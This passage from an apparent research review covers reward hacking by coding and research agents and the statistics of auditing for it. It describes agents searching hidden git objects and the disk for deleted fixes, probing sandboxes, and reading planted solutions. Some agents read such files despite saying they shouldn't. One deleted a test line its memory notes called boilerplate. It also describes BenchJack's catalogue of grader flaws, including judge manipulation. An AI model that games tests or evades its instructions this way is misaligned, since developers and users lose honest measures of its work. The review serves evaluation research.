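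That perfect score excludes the eight trajectories on which the two people disagreed, which were probably the hardest. Even for clear cases, 31 correct verdicts out of 31 are compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%. The two people agreed on whether a pass was legitimate or unearned for 87% of the trajectories, but both put most trajectories in the same category, so they would have agreed on about 83% by chance. One of them was consistently stricter, which suggests that they applied different standards rather than making random mistakes.

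Jain reports no comparison between Cursor's auditing model and human judges. The audit's finding that Opus 4.8 often copied fixes is still credible because the sealed runs support it, but the exact percentage depends on the model's error rate, which nobody has published.

### How many trajectories an audit needs

The earlier estimate of how many trajectories a person must read to find a rare hack is based on the probability that a random sample contains none. If a share *p* of trajectories contain a hack, that probability is (1 − *p*)^*n* for a sample of *n*. At a rate of 2%, an audit of 50 trajectories misses every hack 36% of the time, since 0.98^50 ≈ 0.36.

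| True share that cheat | Chance of finding none in 50 | In 150 | In 300 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 36% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 61% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 86% | 74% |

If an auditor finds no cheating in 300 random trajectories, they can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%, because a higher rate would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trajectories, so it rises to about 6% for a sample of 50 with no cheating.

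Human reviewers miss some cases of cheating, so Mohl and colleagues multiply the cheating rate by the share of cases the reviewer detects. To rule out a rate of 5%, a perfect reviewer needs to check about 59 trajectories and find no cheating, while a reviewer who misses half of all cases needs to check about 119. If the second reviewer finds no cheating in 300 trajectories, the upper limit on the true rate is about 2%, compared with 1% for a perfect reviewer.

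The calculation also assumes that the trajectories are independent, but a leak is usually in the environment, so many trajectories may share it. Suppose 2% of environments leak and every agent in them uses the leak. An auditor who reads 300 trajectories, 15 from each of 20 environments, has a 67% chance of seeing no leak. Reading one trajectory from each of 300 environments would reduce that chance to 0.2%.

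When cheating is rare, auditors can save time by reading a larger share of the flagged trajectories than of the unflagged ones. Mohl and colleagues aimed to read 25 of each per benchmark and weighted the results to match the full set. Suppose a scanner flags 100 of 1,000 trajectories, and people find 10 violations among 25 flagged trajectories and one among 25 unflagged ones. The weighted estimate is 40 violations among the 100 flagged trajectories and 36 among the 900 unflagged ones. Someone who read only flagged trajectories would have missed nearly half of the estimated violations. But the estimate of 36 is based on a single case, so the auditor should read more unflagged trajectories before relying on it.

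During training, the most useful attempts for an auditor to read are often those that were the only success in their group, because a hack among them produces the largest update. An auditor who starts with these attempts also needs a separate random sample to estimate the overall rate of hacking.

### Why a clean audit goes out of date

An audit's findings apply to the model that produced the trajectories. Luo and colleagues compared several generations of models on the original version of SWE-Bench Pro. For each model, they counted the tasks with at least one confirmed violation, using only tasks that the compared models had passed.

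| Model | Developer | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 49 | 24% |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 49 | 73% |
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 96 | 0% |

An auditor who had examined GPT-5.1 would have found violations on only two of the 104 tasks and might have decided that the benchmark was safe. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited the same faults far more often. The later fall in violations is just as hard to predict from the earlier results. GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 96 tasks, so its true rate on similar tasks is probably below about 3%, but that limit does not apply to its successor.

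The models did not all have the same access to the network and the repository's history, which may explain some of the differences between them. The choice of tasks also matters, since a model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, and the task then drops out of the comparison. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had violations on 12 of those 13. On the 36 tasks that both passed, Fable 5's violation rate was still 67%, so this effect explains only a small part of the fall in violations.

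A model can change much faster during training than between releases. In the early *CoHARL* pilot, fabricated completion more than doubled in ten training steps, so an audit every hundred steps could have missed the whole change. Developers need to schedule audits by how much training has taken place. Xiaomi audited MiMo-V2.6 regularly during training.

Repaired tasks also need another audit. In three case studies, Luo and colleagues found that blocking the route an agent had used to get an answer could leave another route to it open. They therefore replayed the recorded hack against each repaired task, ran new attempts, and judged the new passes by the original standard. If there were no legitimate passes after the repair, they did not consider the task ready for use, because the repair might have made it impossible.

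Some of these audits should stay separate from the reward, because penalizing the hacks that reviewers detect can push the model toward the ones they miss. A second group of reviewers, whose verdicts never affect training, can check whether hacking has declined overall.

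## What agents do when the answer is not there

Removing the answers from an environment does not necessarily stop agents from looking for them. Gui gave coding agents difficult tasks in a sealed environment and recorded where they searched. He had deleted the later commits, blocked the network and left no other copy of the source code on the machine. The 20 tasks came from three large open-source projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg, and LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers. He ran nine models three times on each task, for 540 runs, with the same harness, tools and instructions.

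The agents could read the project but not edit it, and had to propose a fix as a written plan. Gui chose tasks where repeated attempts had earned very different rewards, because such tasks are usually near the limit of what a model can do.

One task asked for a repair to the part of Linux that combines several network connections into one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that benchmark builders often copy a repository at an old commit, so the fix might still be in the copy. It looked for later commits in several places, tried the network, and searched the disk for a second copy of the source. When all of this failed, it settled on its own plan.

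In a task on a video decoder, GLM 5.3 Flash recalled that FFmpeg's developers had already fixed the bug. It tried to download the current code, then tried again in case the first attempt had failed without an error message. It eventually worked out a fix from the code it already had.

### Three levels of severity

Gui grades these searches by how far they go beyond what a developer could legitimately look at. The least serious searches use ordinary version-control features or the project's public site to look for work done after the base commit. Developers use the same features every day, and a repository can contain newer work for innocent reasons.

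Gui assigns high severity to searches of Git's internal storage for commits that no branch or tag leads to, which take specialized knowledge and are rarely part of ordinary programming. He reserves the critical level for agents that search outside the repository for a newer copy of the source or the hidden tests, or that probe the limits of the sandbox. On a developer's own computer, the same search could reach other projects and passwords.

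Gui's sandbox contained its agents, but in July 2026 agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

Gui counts recall from training as honest work, along with listing a project's full history, even if the list happens to show later commits. He also excludes agents that only check whether they can write to a folder, because he considers this a failure to follow instructions rather than a search for the answer.

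It is sometimes hard to tell a search for the answer from ordinary debugging. Gui accepts that in one task, looking through the installed software packages was a reasonable way to investigate a fault in FFmpeg's build configuration. The same reasoning could excuse other searches that he counts. For example, when an audio chip's firmware (its built-in software) failed to load because of a wrong filename, a developer might well have looked at the installed firmware files. Gui reports no error rate for his labels, so the totals may include some legitimate searches.

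Nearly every model looked for the answer, and at least one did so on 18 of the 20 tasks. The other two tasks were small edits, one correcting an email address in a copyright notice and the other adding a media type to an image format. The models differed widely. On the last ten tasks in Gui's list, MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched for the answer on nine, while Kimi K2.7 did nothing suspicious apart from the package search that Gui considers reasonable. Gui combines the three runs on each task, so his results don't show what share of runs included a search.

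Claude Opus 4.8 did not look for the answer in any of its 60 runs. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem users reported in earlier ones, but this is too broad. Cursor's audit found the same model copying published fixes in most of its successful attempts on SWE-Bench Pro. Cursor left the network open and used a different harness and different prompts. Opus 4.8 may rarely search for an answer when none is available, but still copy a fix that is easy to reach.

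### Is the search a learned shortcut?

Gui takes the position that the models learned to search in training environments that leaked the answer. His study can't establish this, because he tested finished models and didn't change their training.

Some of his evidence fits the claim. Models from different companies searched in similar ways, and DeepSeek's reasoning accurately described how developers build these environments. Xiaomi's earlier experiment also supports it, since Qwen3-32B searched the project history increasingly often as it trained in images that contained the fixes.

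But a model could have acquired the habit in other ways. People have discussed the SWE-bench leak publicly since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on descriptions of it. Many developers also train models to imitate other models' trajectories, which could pass the habit on. And looking for an existing fix is often sensible. A programmer with a bug in open-source software would usually check whether somebody had already fixed it, and Gui doesn't mention any instruction that prohibited this.

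One of Gui's results complicates the claim. Xiaomi cleaned and repeatedly attacked the training environments for MiMo-V2.6-Flash's model family before training, but the model still looked for deleted commits in one LLVM task and searched the disk in several others. Either the cleaning left enough leaks for the model to learn this habit, or the model learned it somewhere else.

Removing leaked answers from the environment may be a slow way to break a model's habit of searching for them. The reward applies to the whole attempt, so rewarding a legitimate fix also reinforces any futile search that came before it.

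### A model trained with the route blocked

*SWE-Master* describes a model trained with one such route blocked. Its developers first trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to imitate successful trajectories from two stronger models, then used reinforcement learning. In both stages, an agent that tried to display the project's history got a warning instead.

The developers then tested the model on SWE-bench Verified with the block in place and again with it removed.

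| Training | Solved with route blocked | Solved with route open | Attempts that searched for the fix | Share of those that passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Imitation only | 57.8% | 57.0% | 51 | 56.8% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 61.4% | 58.4% | 28 | 57.1% |

Neither version gained anything from the open route, and attempts that searched for the fix passed about as often as the rest. The developers say the model never had a chance to learn to use the history, so its searches worked less well than ordinary repair. Drops of 0.8 and 3.0 points on 500 tasks could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that opening the route did any harm.

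A simpler explanation for the lack of any gain is that the later commits may have been missing from the images used for this test, in which case even a skilled searcher would have found nothing. *SWE-Master* doesn't specify whether they were still there.

After imitation training, the model still looked for the fix in 51 of 500 attempts, although the harness had blocked access to it in every example the model learned from. This suggests that a model can start searching without first being rewarded for finding an answer. The number fell to 28 after reinforcement learning with the same block, which seems to have weakened the tendency without removing it.

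To test Gui's claim directly, the developers would also have needed a copy of the model trained with the route open and the fixes in place. If that copy had searched much more often, and kept searching in sealed environments, that would have been good evidence that it had learned a shortcut.

### When reinforcement learning barely produced the habit

The AI research group EleutherAI tried to produce reward hacking and found it surprisingly difficult. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of deliberate weakness in their verifiers. One verifier, for example, accepts any program that contains a particular comment. Each weakness can be worked out from hints in the problem descriptions. A secure verifier also checks each solution, and the difference between the two rewards gives a rough measure of hacking.

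The researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in many variations of this set-up. Hacking increased very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly asked the model to look for hacks. In one run, the difference between the two rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Even this difference overstates the hacking, because many apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution that were faulty but passed weak tests.

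An exploitable reward is therefore not enough to produce the habit. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a shortcut that the model sometimes takes, and these models may have found the weaknesses too rarely. That would explain why asking them to look made a difference. It would also help explain why Xiaomi got a different result with a larger Qwen model, because a fix stored in a repository's history solves the whole task at once and an agent can come across it during ordinary exploration.

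How often a model hacks without being asked also depends on the starting model. EleutherAI next trained models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of hack and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each exploited about 35% of the new weaknesses. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. The same leaking environment might therefore give one model a lasting habit of hacking and have little effect on another.

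### Effects beyond the hacked tasks

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) reports that a model that was rewarded for hacking its training tasks, and learned to do so, also began to misbehave in other settings. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment* because nobody trained the model to behave that way.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites two more studies with similar results. In one, rewarding simple forms of gaming led models to tamper with their own rewards. In the other, agents trained in deliberately vulnerable environments went on to attack outside systems in simulated evaluations to get higher rewards.

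Researchers in these studies controlled the training, so they have better evidence than Gui of its effects. Their results make his explanation plausible, since a habit that spreads to new kinds of misbehaviour could also persist in a sealed repository. But they don't show how the commercial models in his study came to search for fixes. EleutherAI's results also suggest that not every model would react to training on hacks in the same way.

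These wider effects give developers a stronger reason to close leaks before training than inflated benchmark scores do. A developer can discard a false score and rerun the test, but if a model has learned to hack, it may need more training to remove the habit.

### Planted answers and more explicit instructions

If agents keep looking for answers, the easiest response is to tell them not to, as Poolside did. Other researchers have since measured how much such instructions help.

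Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each of the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, and installed a monitor that records any access to those files. Every alarm corresponds to a real access, so the monitor avoids the errors of a language-model judge. It misses any other kind of hack, so the measured hacking rates are lower bounds.

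They tested five models with no instruction and with four increasingly specific instructions. The table shows the percentage of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 34.5 | 30.7 | 22.7 | 44.9 | 47.7 |
| Avoid any vulnerability | 15.9 | 17.4 | 11.8 | 25.0 | 59.8 |
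| Avoid any information leak | 5.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 52.3 |
| Don't access solutions or tests | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| Don't read this folder | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 16.3 |

A general warning cut the rate roughly in half for every model except Gemini. Roth and colleagues consider this the most realistic case, because a developer who knew about a leak would close it. The much lower rates in the last two rows show that most models obey a specific prohibition, but a developer can write one only for shortcuts someone has already thought of.

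Gemini's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the general warning, but with fewer than 90 runs in each group, chance could explain the increase. The evidence that the warning did not lower the rate is much stronger. Even when the instruction named the folder, Gemini opened its files in about one run in six.

Some agents interpreted the instructions narrowly. In one run, GLM-5.2 ran the reference solution and the tests, then reasoned that the instruction prohibited only reading them. In a password-recovery task, Opus 5 consulted the reference solution after a warning about leaks and justified this as looking for the intended method rather than the answer.

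The results without an instruction are harder to interpret. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the note only states that the folder contains solutions and tests, so an agent might reasonably have treated them as task materials. In one run, Opus 5 stated in its final report that it had read a test file containing the reference solution, and offered to redo the work without it. A user could act on that disclosure, but an automatic verifier would still give the full reward.

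Agents accessed the planted files more often on harder tasks, as Gui also found, but they usually did so early. With the general warning, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run, whereas Gui's agents typically started searching after an honest attempt had stalled. Roth and colleagues had put the answers in the agent's working folder, where an ordinary look around would reveal them, which may explain the difference.

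### A stricter prompt for security puzzles

In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the AI security company Dreadnode tested instructions on a wider range of models. They ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench puzzles. Each agent had web-search tools, and solutions to the puzzles had been published online.

Each model attempted every puzzle once under each of three conditions. In the first, the prompt gave no instruction about cheating. In the second, the prompt told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading the secret text from the environment. In the third, the prompt said that the evaluation was monitored, listed the prohibited actions, and threatened automatic failure. A language model and a pattern search checked every run, and a person resolved the remaining disagreements.

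| Instruction | Runs with attempted cheating | Passes without cheating | Passes with cheating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 33.0% | 132 | 78 |
| Standard | 18.6% | 174 | 30 |
| Strict | 8.5% | 174 | 11 |

The row for the standard instruction covers 21 models, because the researchers excluded one whose agent mostly ended its runs without doing anything.

These rates are far higher than the 0.3% that CAISI found on Cybench, partly because Kouremetis and colleagues also counted failed attempts. In the first condition, they counted web searches for solutions even though nobody had told the agents not to search. Part of the fall from 33.0% may therefore come from agents that followed the rule once they knew it. The 8.5% is better evidence of a willingness to break rules, because the strict prompt left little doubt about what it prohibited. In seven of those runs, the agent mentioned the rule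 before breaking it.

Most of the cheated passes seem not to have depended on cheating. Between the first and third conditions, the number of cheated passes fell by 67 and the number of clean passes rose by 42, so the total fell by only 25. Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles without an instruction, 11 of them with cheating, and 20 with the standard instruction, all without cheating. Similarly, in Cursor's sealed runs it could solve most of the tasks on which it had copied the fix.

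The instructions worked much better against web searches than against attempts to find the answer in the agent's own environment. Between the first and third conditions, the number of runs in which the agent searched the web for solutions fell from 161 to 25, but the number in which it probed its environment rose from 15 to 20. That rise is small enough to be chance, but seven models that didn't probe their environment when given no instruction did so under the strict one. This may mean that some agents switched methods when the prompt forbade web searches.

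Each model ran each puzzle only once per condition, so the results for individual models are uncertain. Even when the model cheated in neither run, the outcome of a puzzle changed between conditions 18.9% of the time. Kouremetis (2026) wrote in a shorter post with the same title that the instructions had increased cheating in four models. The full paper attributes the apparent increases to chance, which is the safer reading.

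The strict prompt changed several things at once, so the study doesn't show whether the list of prohibited actions, the threat or the mention of monitoring caused most of the improvement. If agents behaved better mainly because the prompt mentioned monitoring, they might behave worse in ordinary use, where prompts usually don't mention it.

The UK's AI Security Institute also found that all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested tried to get around the rules of its security tasks, even though the rules were clear, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

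### How much models differ

Phan and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, built CheatBench to compare this behaviour across different kinds of work. Each environment combines a demanding task, a context in which the user would expect independent work, and a planted clue that leads to the answer. In one, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. An agent that tries to read the coordinates is counted as cheating, even if it fails, but one that only notices the clue is not.

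The benchmark has ten categories, and an agent's overall score is the average of its category scores. Most of these are the percentage of runs in which the agent tried to cheat. The software category counts a task if any attempt involved cheating, and another category measures how far an agent shifts its estimates toward the user's opinion. The table shows the overall score and three of the category scores.

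| Model | Overall (%) | Mathematical research (%) | Office and professional work (%) | Software engineering (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39 | 82 | 45 | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 92 | 100 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 90 | 55 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70 | 75 | 94 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72 | 95 | 100 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 | 52 | 100 | 68 |
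| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75 | 98 | 40 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 78 | 98 | 55 | 15 |

GPT-6 Sol never looked for the existing fix in the software tasks, but it cheated in every run of the professional work. Its developers may have trained it not to search repositories, where the problem is well known, and that training may not have carried over to other work. CheatBench can't confirm this, because the categories differ in many ways. But developers who train a model not to cheat should test it on kinds of shortcut that were not part of that training, just as they use held-out environments to measure skill.

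Some of the results depend on what a user would expect. In the mathematics category, for example, the agent has to prove an unproven statement and finds a link to a claimed proof. Phan and colleagues argue that people don't usually list every form of dishonesty they want to rule out, so an agent should infer what is ruled out from the context. This makes the test closer to ordinary use, but some readers will disagree about particular cases.

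When Phan and colleagues added a reminder such as "Don't cheat!", models often cheated much less, but not always. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when the reminder told it to submit its own work. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers, says such reminders can work because developers have trained models to follow instructions almost too closely. But he says imprecise wording can have unintended consequences, as it did when GLM-5.2 ran the files it was not supposed to read.

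Agents sometimes cheat even after stating that they shouldn't. In one CheatBench task, Opus 5 had to design a protein so that its manager could assess its ability. After the checking program rejected seven of its designs, it found a colleague's submission. It wrote that using the colleague's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look, then opened the file in its next action. A monitor that relied on the agent's stated intentions would have missed this. In general, agents that suspected their honesty was being tested did not cheat less often than the others.

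Small changes to the set-up can alter the results as much as a change of model. In a chess task, Phan and colleagues replaced a sentence about beating the best chess programs with one about showing ability against other players, and cheating fell sharply. Switching from the developer's own harness to a general one raised Muse Spark 1.3's average cheating rate from 41.6% to 96.6%, but hardly changed GPT-6 Astra's. These averages exclude the category on users' opinions, which doesn't use a harness. A low rate in one harness is therefore weak evidence about how the same model will behave in another.

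## Why executable tests leak more easily than static test data

In a multiple-choice test, a model without tools reads a question and returns a letter, and a program running elsewhere compares the letter with the answer key. The model cannot reach the key during the test, so it can know the answers only from training. An agent that repairs software needs a copy of the project, tools to change files and often a network connection, and the verifier has to run the code that the agent wrote. The answers or the tests can leak through any of these, and the agent may be able to interfere with its own grading.

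| Route | Nearest equivalent for static data | Safeguard that detects it | What the safeguard misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers left in the environment | An answer key in the file given to the model | Searching the environment before the run, by hand and with an attacking agent | Copies in places that neither thought to search |
| Answers on the network | Published answers, learned in training or found by web search | Comparing an open run with a sealed one | Fixes the model memorized, and copies on permitted services |
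| Readable tests | Test questions in the training data | Auditing which files the agent opened | Tests that reached the agent through the harness or its training data |
| A verifier the agent can influence | An answer checker that accepts badly matched text | Attacking the verifier in advance and grading again in a fresh sandbox | Attacks nobody tried, and wrong patches that pass weak tests |
| Information carried by scores | The same: repeated submissions to a leaderboard | A final run on new tests that nobody has used | Any fault that the old and new tests share |
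| Memory kept between tasks | Test questions in a later model's training data | Searching the notes, and a rerun with empty memory | Paraphrased notes in the search, and anything the model itself has learned in the rerun |

The jump that Adams and colleagues investigated at Poolside came from answers left in the environment, and *MiMo-V2.6* describes the same problem with files left over from building a project. Static data rarely leaks this way because the builder has no reason to give the model anything except the questions.

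Whether answers leak through the network depends more on the agent's tools than on the kind of test. Jain found that Opus 4.8 took most of its copied fixes from the web, but static questions leak in the same way once a model can search. Shao and colleagues examined 494 passing attempts at Frontier Science, a set of scientific problems, and judged 67% of the scores misleading, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and transcribed its solution. In a hand-labelled subset, attempts that closely matched the source averaged 0.850, and the others averaged 0.403. Executable tests are more exposed to this kind of leak because the agent usually cannot do the task without tools.

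An agent that can read the tests can write code that works only for those tests, as in Rajan's attacks. SpecBench's comparison of visible and held-out tests would be useless if the agent could read both. The unfair tests in OpenAI's audits reward a related kind of leak, because usually only a model that has memorized the fix can pass them.

An agent's memory can carry over habits from earlier tasks as well as answers. One of SEAR's agents kept notes that contained held-out instructions word for word. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a case where Claude Sonnet 5 faced a test with a contradictory line, which no honest program could pass. Without memory, it left the test unchanged in all six runs, but with a note from earlier tasks, it deleted the line in all six. In one of the runs with the note, it cited ten similar cases from its notes and dismissed the instruction not to change tests as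 boilerplate. This is only one case, but a search for leaked answers would be unlikely to flag such a note. The task's own verifier does not check memory either, so *Who Remembers What?* (2026) leaves the verifiers of seven existing datasets unchanged and adds separate tests of what an agent's memory retains and leaks.

### How scores reveal tests that nobody has read

The cases provide little information about how a hidden test can leak through its score alone. The mathematics of such leaks comes from machine learning contests with static data. Kaggle, which hosts such contests, publishes the test questions but withholds the answers. Contestants submit answers, see their scores on part of the test, and try again. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed how much a contestant can learn from those scores.

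Suppose a contestant submits 100 lists of random guesses at 100 withheld yes-or-no answers. A typical list gets 50 right, give or take about 5. The contestant keeps the lists that scored 50 or more, which average about 54 correct, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages, so the final list gets about 70 right. The contestant has seen none of the answers and learned nothing about the subject, and would still get about 50% on new questions.

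With *k* submissions and *n* answers, the false advantage grows at least in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). Blum and Hardt tried the attack on 12,000 random answers, of which 4,000 counted toward the public score. The attack strongly inflated the public score, while accuracy on the other 8,000 answers stayed near 50%.

The number of hidden tests a program passes carries the same kind of information. In *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, agents can submit their work many times during a run. One agent reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal submitted 224 times in 12 hours and used separate scores for each part of its answer to decide what to fix. Using feedback this way is sensible, but detailed feedback can also reveal the target. According to Shao and colleagues, *EdgeBench*'s developers found agents reconstructing hidden targets from feedback while they were building the benchmark.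 In the feedback case with paired scores, the inflation was 0.835 on a scale where full credit for an empty submission counts as 1.

### Choosing the best of twenty checkpoints

A developer can be misled by scores without attacking anything. During training, developers save versions of the model called checkpoints, test them and keep the best. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of passing any of 100 hidden tasks. The standard error of each score is

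√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points.

If the scores are independent, the highest of 20 will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate. The best checkpoint will therefore appear to solve about 59% of the tasks, 9 points above its true rate. The overestimate is about 3 points when choosing between two checkpoints and about 12.5 when choosing among 100. It shrinks with more tasks. With 731, the size of SWE-Bench Pro's public set, the overestimate for the best of 20 is only about 3.5 points.

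Real checkpoints tend to pass the same easy tasks, so their scores rise and fall together. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, the inflation on 100 tasks falls from 9.3 points to 6.6. Checkpoints also differ in skill. If their true pass rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the errors are again independent, the highest of 20 scores will be about 13 points above the average, and about half of that gap will reflect greater skill. Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint is still worthwhile, but the developer needs new tests to measure its skill. Rerunning it on the old tasks removes the luck in its attempts, but not any chance advantage it has on those particular tasks.

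*EdgeBench* controlled for this kind of luck when testing whether agents learn during a long run. It gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run or in six separate two-hour attempts. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the best separate attempt 36.1, so extra chances alone do not explain the continuous run's higher score. The comparison does not separate what the agent learned about the task from what it learned about the judge.

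### Limiting what a score reveals

Blum and Hardt proposed a method, the Ladder, that releases fewer scores. It gives a team a new score only if the latest submission beats the team's best released score by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of 5 points, the released score can improve only about 20 times between 0 and 100, however often the team submits. In the attack above, most submissions would get the same score back, so the contestant could not tell the better guesses from the worse ones.

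The error under this rule provably grows no faster than the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*, apart from constants and a smaller logarithmic term. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions therefore raises the bound by about a quarter, whereas the error from the attack on ordinary scores can grow tenfold. No rule can reduce the worst-case error below about √(log *k*/*n*), even if all the submissions are fixed in advance, so the Ladder cannot eliminate the inflation from choosing among checkpoints.

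A second version sets the margin automatically, at about one standard error of the difference between two submissions. For two independent checkpoints that each pass half of 100 tasks, the margin is about 7 points. A developer who followed this rule would miss small improvements, but a 100-task test can't reliably detect them.

The limit applies to each participant, so using several accounts weakens it. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of answers needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Several teams at one company would create a similar problem if they tested their models on the same hidden tasks and shared the results.

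*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a reusable holdout method called Thresholdout, which compares a result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which reveals only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. Thresholdout also adds random noise to the threshold, which makes it harder to work out the exact held-out result by asking many similar questions.

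An experiment testing Thresholdout used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples with random labels, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. An analyst chose 500 of 10,000 variables that seemed related to the label in both sets, and built a classifier from them. The ordinary held-out score was over 63%, because the analyst had already used the held-out data to choose the variables. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting.

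The method allows very many questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), its main limit is that the number of bad hypotheses it can handle grows only with the square of the held-out set's size. The formal guarantee also needs far more data than an agent benchmark has. For 100 questions, at most one of which reveals overfitting, the theorem requires about 1.4 million held-out examples to keep answers within 10 points at 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues' experiment worked with looser settings than their proof requires, but the guarantee doesn't cover those settings.

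Thresholdout also assumes that the training and held-out data come from the same source. SpecBench's visible and held-out tests differ on purpose, so the large gaps between their scores would use up Thresholdout's budget almost at once, even where the gaps come from a lack of skill. Developers of agent benchmarks can still adopt the simpler parts of both methods, such as reporting only clear improvements, limiting the number of submissions and replacing tests after heavy use.

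Even without such rules, a contest may show little overfitting. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle contest on photo quality and found that the differences between public and private scores were no larger than chance would produce. They suggest that contestants who check only whether a new submission clearly beats their previous best are, in effect, already following the Ladder. Reinforcement learning uses scores very differently from these contestants.

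### Why training on a hidden test goes further

Choosing among 20 checkpoints reveals at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of information about a test. A pass-or-fail reward reveals at most one bit, but a training step with 25,000 rollouts, about the number in *MiMo-V2.6*, can reveal up to 25,000 bits. Dwork and colleagues prove that if an analyst receives *b* bits about the held-out data, the chance of a misleading result grows by a factor of at most 2 to the power *b*. For the checkpoints, that factor is 20, which a larger test can offset. For the training step, it is so large that the bound no longer rules out severe overfitting, though the model does not necessarily learn 25,000 bits about the tests.

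Training also changes what the model produces, whereas choosing among checkpoints only selects from models that already exist. The chosen checkpoint may happen to suit the hidden tests, which inflates its score by a few standard errors. Training reinforces whatever passes, which gives the model more chances to find something that suits the tests even better. In principle, the model could reach 100% on the tests used in training and still fail others.

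The Ladder would not solve this problem, because it returns a new result only when an attempt clearly beats the previous best. Most groups of attempts would then have no differences in reward for the model to learn from. Developers therefore still need held-out tests to measure how much of what the model learns is real skill.

### When the agent can influence the verifier

The grader of a static test normally compares an answer's text with the key, but a verifier that runs an agent's program gives the agent a chance to affect the grading itself. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Hao Wang's team at the University of California, Berkeley, searched for such weaknesses in ten agent benchmarks. Their program, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark grades work, look for flaws and then try to earn the highest score without solving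 the tasks. BenchJack has to start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions that an ordinary agent would have.

The team groups the flaws into eight kinds:

- the agent and the grader share an environment;
- the agent can reach the reference answers;
- the grader runs code or data that the agent controls;
- text in the agent's answer can manipulate a language-model judge;
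- the grader accepts loosely matching text;
- the scoring rules leave out part of the task;
- the grader trusts results that the agent could have altered;
- the agent has permissions that it does not need.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws and earned near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. Counting flaws is a poor way to compare benchmarks because many flaws affected only one task, while sharing an environment or accepting altered results could expose a whole benchmark.

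Like the scores in Rajan's audit, these scores measure what an attacker could do, not how often ordinary agents do it. They also depend on the attacker. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's earlier audit reached 73% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. BenchJack later exceeded 90% on it.

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. One round of patches blocked almost all the original attacks, but when BenchJack attacked again, its success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. The benchmarks that stayed secure separated the agent from the grader, scored results by fixed rules and read them in a strict format. Where the agent and the grader shared an environment, patching the code helped little, and the team concluded that such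 benchmarks need a new design.

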